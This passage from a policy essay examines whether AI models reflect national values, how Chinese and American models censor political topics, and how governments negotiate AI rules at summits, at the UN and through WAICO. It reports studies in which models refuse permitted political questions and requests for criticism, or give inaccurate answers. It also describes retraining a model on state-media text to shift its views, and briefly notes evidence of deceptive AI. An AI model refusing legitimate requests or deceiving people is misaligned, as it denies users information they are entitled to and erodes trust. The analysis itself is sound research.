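| Arabic | −0.022 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| Russian | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.064 |
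| Hindi | 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.108 |

These figures measure how much each model improved on its own default answers in English, so a local model whose defaults were already closer to local values had less room to improve. Jais and YandexGPT were also small versions, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) compared with Qwen3's 235 billion. The table shows that the local models were worse at adjusting on request, but this does not mean their default values were more foreign.

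### How stable are the scores?

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often shifted models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries. In a hiring exercise, models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist or collectivist. Their preferences changed when they had to give reasons first and, for some values, when the instructions called them a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

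Khan's team also re-examined a widely discussed finding that GPT-4o values people's lives differently depending on their nationality. The original test forced the model to choose between countries. When the team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the average distance between GPT-4o and the countries in Tao's study. In 42 per cent of the cases they could check, the noise was larger than the differences between models.

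This is strong evidence against rankings of individual models, but weaker evidence against a general Western lean, because Nguyen and Ahmad compared noise with the differences between models. If all the models lean the same way, those differences will be small relative to the noise, even though the lean is real. Khan and colleagues don't consider such tests fundamentally invalid, and recommend that researchers register their designs in advance.

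The map may still exaggerate the lean. Two of its ten questions are about happiness and trust in other people, and a model trained to be pleasant will probably say it is happy and trusting. Those answers raise its self-expression score, whatever it would write about religion or the family.

A more basic objection is that survey answers may not predict what a model writes in an ordinary conversation. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026). In late 2024, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without mentioning values. Each model then rated, in a separate conversation, how favourable its own descriptions were.

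Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minorities and human rights, and models from Arab countries were less so. Descriptions in Chinese were pro-China. American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, so they don't share a single set of American values. These descriptions are the better evidence that models from different regions carry different values, because users actually ask models to describe politicians. They still can't separate the effect of a model's origin from the effect of the language in its training data.

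### What Chinese models leave out

If Western values in a model are a risk to other countries, so are Chinese political restrictions. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 per cent (ChatGLM) and 60 per cent (BaiChuan) of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent of the time. The American models refused less than 3 per cent of the time.

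About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist, an error that a user who had never heard of him would not notice.

Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training data or technical limits could explain the refusals. Asking in English reduced refusals, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that companies restrict particular subjects to comply with the rules. ChatGLM, which refused least, was based on a version released before the rules took effect. These results fit well with the rules causing the difference, but the study does not prove that they did.

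DeepSeek's models also differ in how much they censor. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model tended to censor and found that the company's V3 model censored only about 13 per cent of them.

The restrictions affect answers about other countries too. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a think tank in Slovakia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. On politically sensitive topics, about one in three answers from Kimi and one in four from DeepSeek turned into official Chinese messages. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon began praising the leadership of the Communist Party of China. On the ten most affected topics, such answers made up 24 per cent of responses in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin.

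The approval process gives companies a reason to make their models overcautious. According to CEIAS, a model must respond acceptably to at least 90 per cent of the 2,000 test questions and may wrongly refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless ones. But companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so they can choose ones unrelated to politics. The study is limited because Claude scored the answers, each model received each question only once per language, and the models ran through an intermediary, which may have altered their behaviour.

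A country that adopts a Chinese model can still use it for many purposes. Chinese models gave clear answers to questions about food, geography and education, except when the questions concerned Taiwan. An app that advises Malaysian farmers would rarely touch a restricted subject, but a school tutoring app for history or politics would. Malaysia's "sovereign" system of 2025 used a DeepSeek model. Pan and Xu warn that companies outside China that build on such models may spread Chinese censorship without realising it.

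### American models and other governments' censorship

American models can also reproduce the views of authoritarian governments. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found 3.1 million documents matching Chinese state-coordinated media in a public collection of training text. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on just 6,400 such documents. When asked in Chinese about Chinese politics, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time.

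Commercial models show the same pattern. In a blind comparison, human judges rated answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions as more favourable than those in English 75.3 per cent of the time. Across 37 countries, the less free a country's press, the more models favoured its government in the local language. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* warns that censored material could reach Chinese speakers abroad through such models.

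This complicates Putin's fear, because a Russian who asks an American model about Russia in Russian may get a more pro-government answer than someone who asks in English. It is still consistent with the finding that translation doesn't bring models closer to the public's values, because where the state controls the press, the text available in a language may reflect the government's views better than the people's.

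A separate problem is that models refuse some requests for political criticism. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, asked ten models for material criticising leaders and governments for its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that punish such criticism, compared with 14 per cent for freer ones. The requests came from Australia, where foreign laws against such criticism do not apply. Claude Sonnet 4 made every protest flyer requested against Trump and King Charles, but none against Xi or Thailand's king. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so developers can evidently avoid these refusals. The board could not determine why the models refused, according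 to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

### Local data, national models and "our values"

The easiest remedy is to let users adjust a model's values through instructions. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for the best wording, which brought open models closer to survey results in several tests. Instructions leave the choice with the user, but they can replace a Western default with a stereotype, as they did with the imagined Russian.

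Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on selected examples. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes CultureLLM, a project that expanded 50 World Values Survey questions into training data for nine cultures. Its models did 8 to 9 per cent better than GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, and nearly as well as GPT-4. Later papers cover the values of particular countries, including Sri Lanka (*LKValues*, 2026) and Indonesia (*Pancasila-Dilemmas*, 2026).

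Building a national model gives a country more control than instructing a foreign one, because people in the country can choose its training data and decide which answers to reward. This control is the best values-based argument for building one, since instructions cannot recover knowledge that a foreign model never learned. But no nation has a single set of values, so a model that perfectly matched the average Indonesian would still misrepresent millions of Indonesians. Matching the majority can also be unjust. If most people in a country think men have more right to scarce jobs than women, a recruitment tool that applied that view would discriminate against women.

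Governments may also define the nation's values to suit themselves. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 86,400 dilemmas in six languages to test models and steer them towards "Chinese Social Values". They describe these as twelve values rooted in Chinese culture, at the national, societal and personal levels. The Chinese Communist Party's official core socialist values have the same number and levels. In the 1980s, Suharto's government required every social organisation in Indonesia to adopt the state ideology, Pancasila, as its sole basis, which helped him control his opponents. Today's researchers may have no such aim, but a ministry could use the same methods to train a model to treat dissent as un-Indonesian or un-Chinese.

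Pan and Xu's comparison of sensitive and less sensitive questions is one way to distinguish cultural adaptation from censorship. Adapting a model to local culture should change its advice about marriage or caring for parents, but it should not stop the model from answering questions about who is in prison and why. A government that wanted a national model only for cultural reasons could publish the list of subjects the model must avoid. Chinese developers must keep a list of at least 10,000 restricted keywords, and those lists are secret.

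## How national differences affect international negotiations

A government that distrusts foreign AI models can build its own or negotiate with the countries that make them. Since 2023, governments have negotiated at four summits, at the UN and in private talks. If their views of AI risk determined the results, countries with the same worries would consistently sign the same texts. If rivalry and self-interest determined them, governments would sign texts that required little of them, avoid organisations run by rivals, and change position when a new leader or market changed what they stood to gain.

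### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, focused on the most advanced models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse them or fail to control them. One passage was about helping developing countries build AI capacity.

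In Seoul in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity as themes alongside safety, but extreme risk stayed on the agenda. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries promised to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon. China had signed at Bletchley but is missing from the list of ministers in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

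The Paris summit of February 2025 had a broader theme. Signatories called for open, inclusive and ethical AI and warned against market concentration, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", while the British government complained that the text did not deal properly with national security. A list of signatories does not show this difference, so it is poor evidence of what a government fears.

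All the major powers signed the summit declaration in New Delhi a year later. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

| Summit | Emphasis of the text | Countries | US | UK | China | India |
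|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Severe risks from advanced models | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | Openness, inclusion and sustainability | 58 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Access and development | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Risk" or "risks" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration but never in the New Delhi declaration, which refers only to "security". "Voluntary" occurs ten times in the New Delhi text but never in Bletchley's. The Paris signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based", according to the copy that Canada's Prime Minister published, but the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention human rights.

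*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the shift in focus from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Most countries build no advanced models, so a summit about access to AI deals with decisions they face. But the hazards were not purely theoretical. A few months later, Bengio spoke of growing evidence that AI systems behave deceptively.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". This criticism applies to access to AI as much as to safety. Developing countries got access onto the agenda but got little of what they wanted. The declaration mentions a charter for spreading basic AI resources more widely, but the charter is also voluntary, and no government promised a specific amount of money or computing power.

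The New Delhi text required little, which may be why it attracted so many signatures. The American government endorsed it at the same summit where Kratsios "totally" rejected global governance of AI, so the endorsement doesn't show that the United States had adopted India's priorities.

Practical cooperation on safety involved far fewer countries than the declarations. At Bletchley, ten governments (the United States, eight of its treaty allies and Singapore), the EU and leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models, according to a UK government (2023) policy paper. China and India joined in a warning about dangerous models but were not part of the testing group. The same ten governments and the EU issued the leaders' declaration at Seoul (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

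### Two resolutions, a panel and a dialogue

In 2024, the United States and China each sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The American one, adopted in March with China as a co-sponsor, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Chinese one, adopted in July with American support, was about helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both were non-binding and covered only civilian AI. The Chinese resolution also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", presumably a complaint about American restrictions on technology, but the United States could support that wording without lifting any of the restrictions.

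In 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but doesn't tell governments what to do. allAfrica (2026) reported that the panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the dialogue opened in Geneva. Even the panel's two co-chairs emphasise different dangers. Bengio worries about catastrophic harm, whereas Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, warns of an "information Armageddon" in which people can't tell fact from fiction.

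In Geneva, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Each position suits the country's own industry. Strict rules would cost American companies a great deal, and Chinese companies gain users abroad by letting people download their models.

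The civil society networks that had called AI neocolonial blamed companies from both countries. They made five demands, which appear in APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026):

- End the extraction of labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI on unfair terms.
- Apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate treaties under which all countries have duties but richer ones do more.
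- Hold companies accountable for harm in their data and AI supply chains.
- Govern data in a way that makes the world more equal.
- Invest in public computing power for the whole world.

In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (Chima, 2026), Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of civil society groups, told governments that the development of AI "is not inevitable". He also argued that they should learn from existing forums on internet policy instead of starting afresh. Many governments, however, including those of the United States and China, believe that AI's development is inevitable. Several of the demands would also burden those two countries more than any others, so these demands are unlikely to succeed whatever other governments think of them.

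### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own forum. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point plan for AI governance and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Carnegie Endowment. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says WAICO will promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

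The founders of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa, but no Western country, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

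Several WAICO members had already signed declarations with quite different priorities. Brazil and Indonesia signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, and the New Delhi declaration, which endorsed access and development, before joining WAICO. They may hold all these views, or they may simply join any forum that could offer them something.

WAICO's main attraction is Chinese technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that Chinese companies offer models close to the best American ones at much lower prices, and let users download and modify them. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and praised China's open-source models, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). He also said the UN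 would soon propose a fund for AI development.

China's training pledge is more modest. Xi announced 5,000 places for developing countries over five years, or 1,000 a year. Even if all of them went to WAICO's 37 other members, each would get about 27 a year.

CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) reports different doubts about WAICO. Michael Caster of the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 fears that WAICO will make state control of information seem normal, and that its members will then promote China's approach in more influential forums. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO may mostly repackage projects China already runs with individual countries, since little is known about its work or funding. But she points out that American policy on foreign access to advanced models has changed rapidly, which makes China look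 like the more predictable partner. She adds that some leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards than Western ones, so WAICO could do some good if it encouraged better testing.

WAICO would lose much of its appeal if China stopped sharing its models. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Dependence would remain a problem even if downloads continued. At a forum in Cairo on AI and modernisation in the Global South, the former Egyptian prime minister Essam Sharaf warned that AI could make developing countries more reliant on foreign software, data and computing power, according to Xinhua's *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026). A downloaded model reduces this dependence, but the country still needs chips to run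 it and, eventually, a newer model to replace it.

China's foreign ministry denies that the country is bypassing the UN. When a journalist asked how WAICO would relate to the UN's work on AI, a spokesman replied that China had always supported governing AI within the UN framework, Xinhua reported. He did not explain how WAICO and the UN would divide the work.

### What the United States and China mean by human control

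Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*. The following week, China announced that the two countries would begin an official AI dialogue, as CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. After another summit in September, the United States announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

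The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026).

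These accounts show how words with several meanings can help countries announce an agreement but make it harder to carry out. "Human control" could mean that an officer approves each strike, that engineers can shut down a model, or that the state supervises the industry. Chatham House says that in China the phrase effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. *Anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, creates a similar problem. Even if leaders leave its meaning open, the officials who run a channel for reporting AI incidents have to decide whether to report only a model that escapes its operators, or also a cyberattack or a chatbot that criticises the party.

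### Autonomous weapons

Governments have spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. On 21 November 2026, at a UN arms conference in Geneva, they agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write the text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

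The delay in the talks on autonomous weapons comes more from disagreement about whether to accept legal limits on weapons that some of the countries are developing than from different ideas of the danger. In 2019 the countries in the talks, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a few military powers can hold up a treaty that most countries want. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but it can't force a country to accept a treaty. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among the three.

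### Forums, trades and suspicion

Governments can object to the forum handling a proposal as well as to the proposal itself. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. Later that month the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which welcomes more international cooperation on AI. The panel only assesses evidence and can't regulate anyone, so the United States probably objected less to its powers than to giving the UN a role in judging AI.

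Countries can also exchange commitments on safety or security for access to technology. When Microsoft invested in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and accept security conditions in return for closer access to American technology. These conditions protected American technology from China, which is different from protecting the public from AI. The deal worked because the American side could withhold that access. No summit has produced a comparable exchange between rich and poor countries, perhaps because summit declarations contain little that anyone could withhold.

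Another obstacle is the suspicion that safety rules protect countries that are already ahead. In Shanghai in July 2026, the former Mongolian president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning", and that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). How far the suspicion is justified depends on the rule. A duty to test only the most powerful models would barely affect Mongolia, because no Mongolian company builds them. Banning the release of powerful models for download could be expensive for Mongolia, because it would have to pay an American or Chinese company for access. Both rules might reduce the same risk, so negotiators who want support from developing countries would do better to start with the testing rule.

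### When ideas and agreements don't match

When the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. Yet that November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

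The United States and China could agree on this narrow point because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and the statement required no inspections, new limits on weapons or changes in trade policy. It was still more than a formality, since the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022 and China had not. The wording was also much clearer than "human control of AI", because a decision to use nuclear weapons is a specific act.

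India and China, by contrast, describe AI in similar terms but have not formed an alliance. Both governments emphasise development and wider access, and both signed the New Delhi declaration. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Indian and Chinese citizens also had the weakest preferences for safety over innovation. But India stayed out of WAICO, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. The most likely reason is rivalry. The two countries have a disputed border, and India wants to speak for developing countries itself, which would be harder inside an organisation based in Shanghai.

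These cases suggest that shared ideas are neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. Ideas affect what governments discuss, and each summit's theme reflected its host's priorities. But leaders can change a country's position quickly. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden, then refused to sign in Paris three weeks after Trump took office, too soon for a change in culture to be the cause.

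A British proposal could be a better test. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India, to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI law.

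American, Chinese and British leaders have all spoken in favour of human control, so their countries should find that principle fairly easy to accept. Disclosure and independent checks would be harder to accept, because American and Chinese companies would have to reveal failures to governments that compete with their own. If both countries accepted those duties in a form that outsiders could verify, that would be good evidence that a shared fear can outweigh rivalry.
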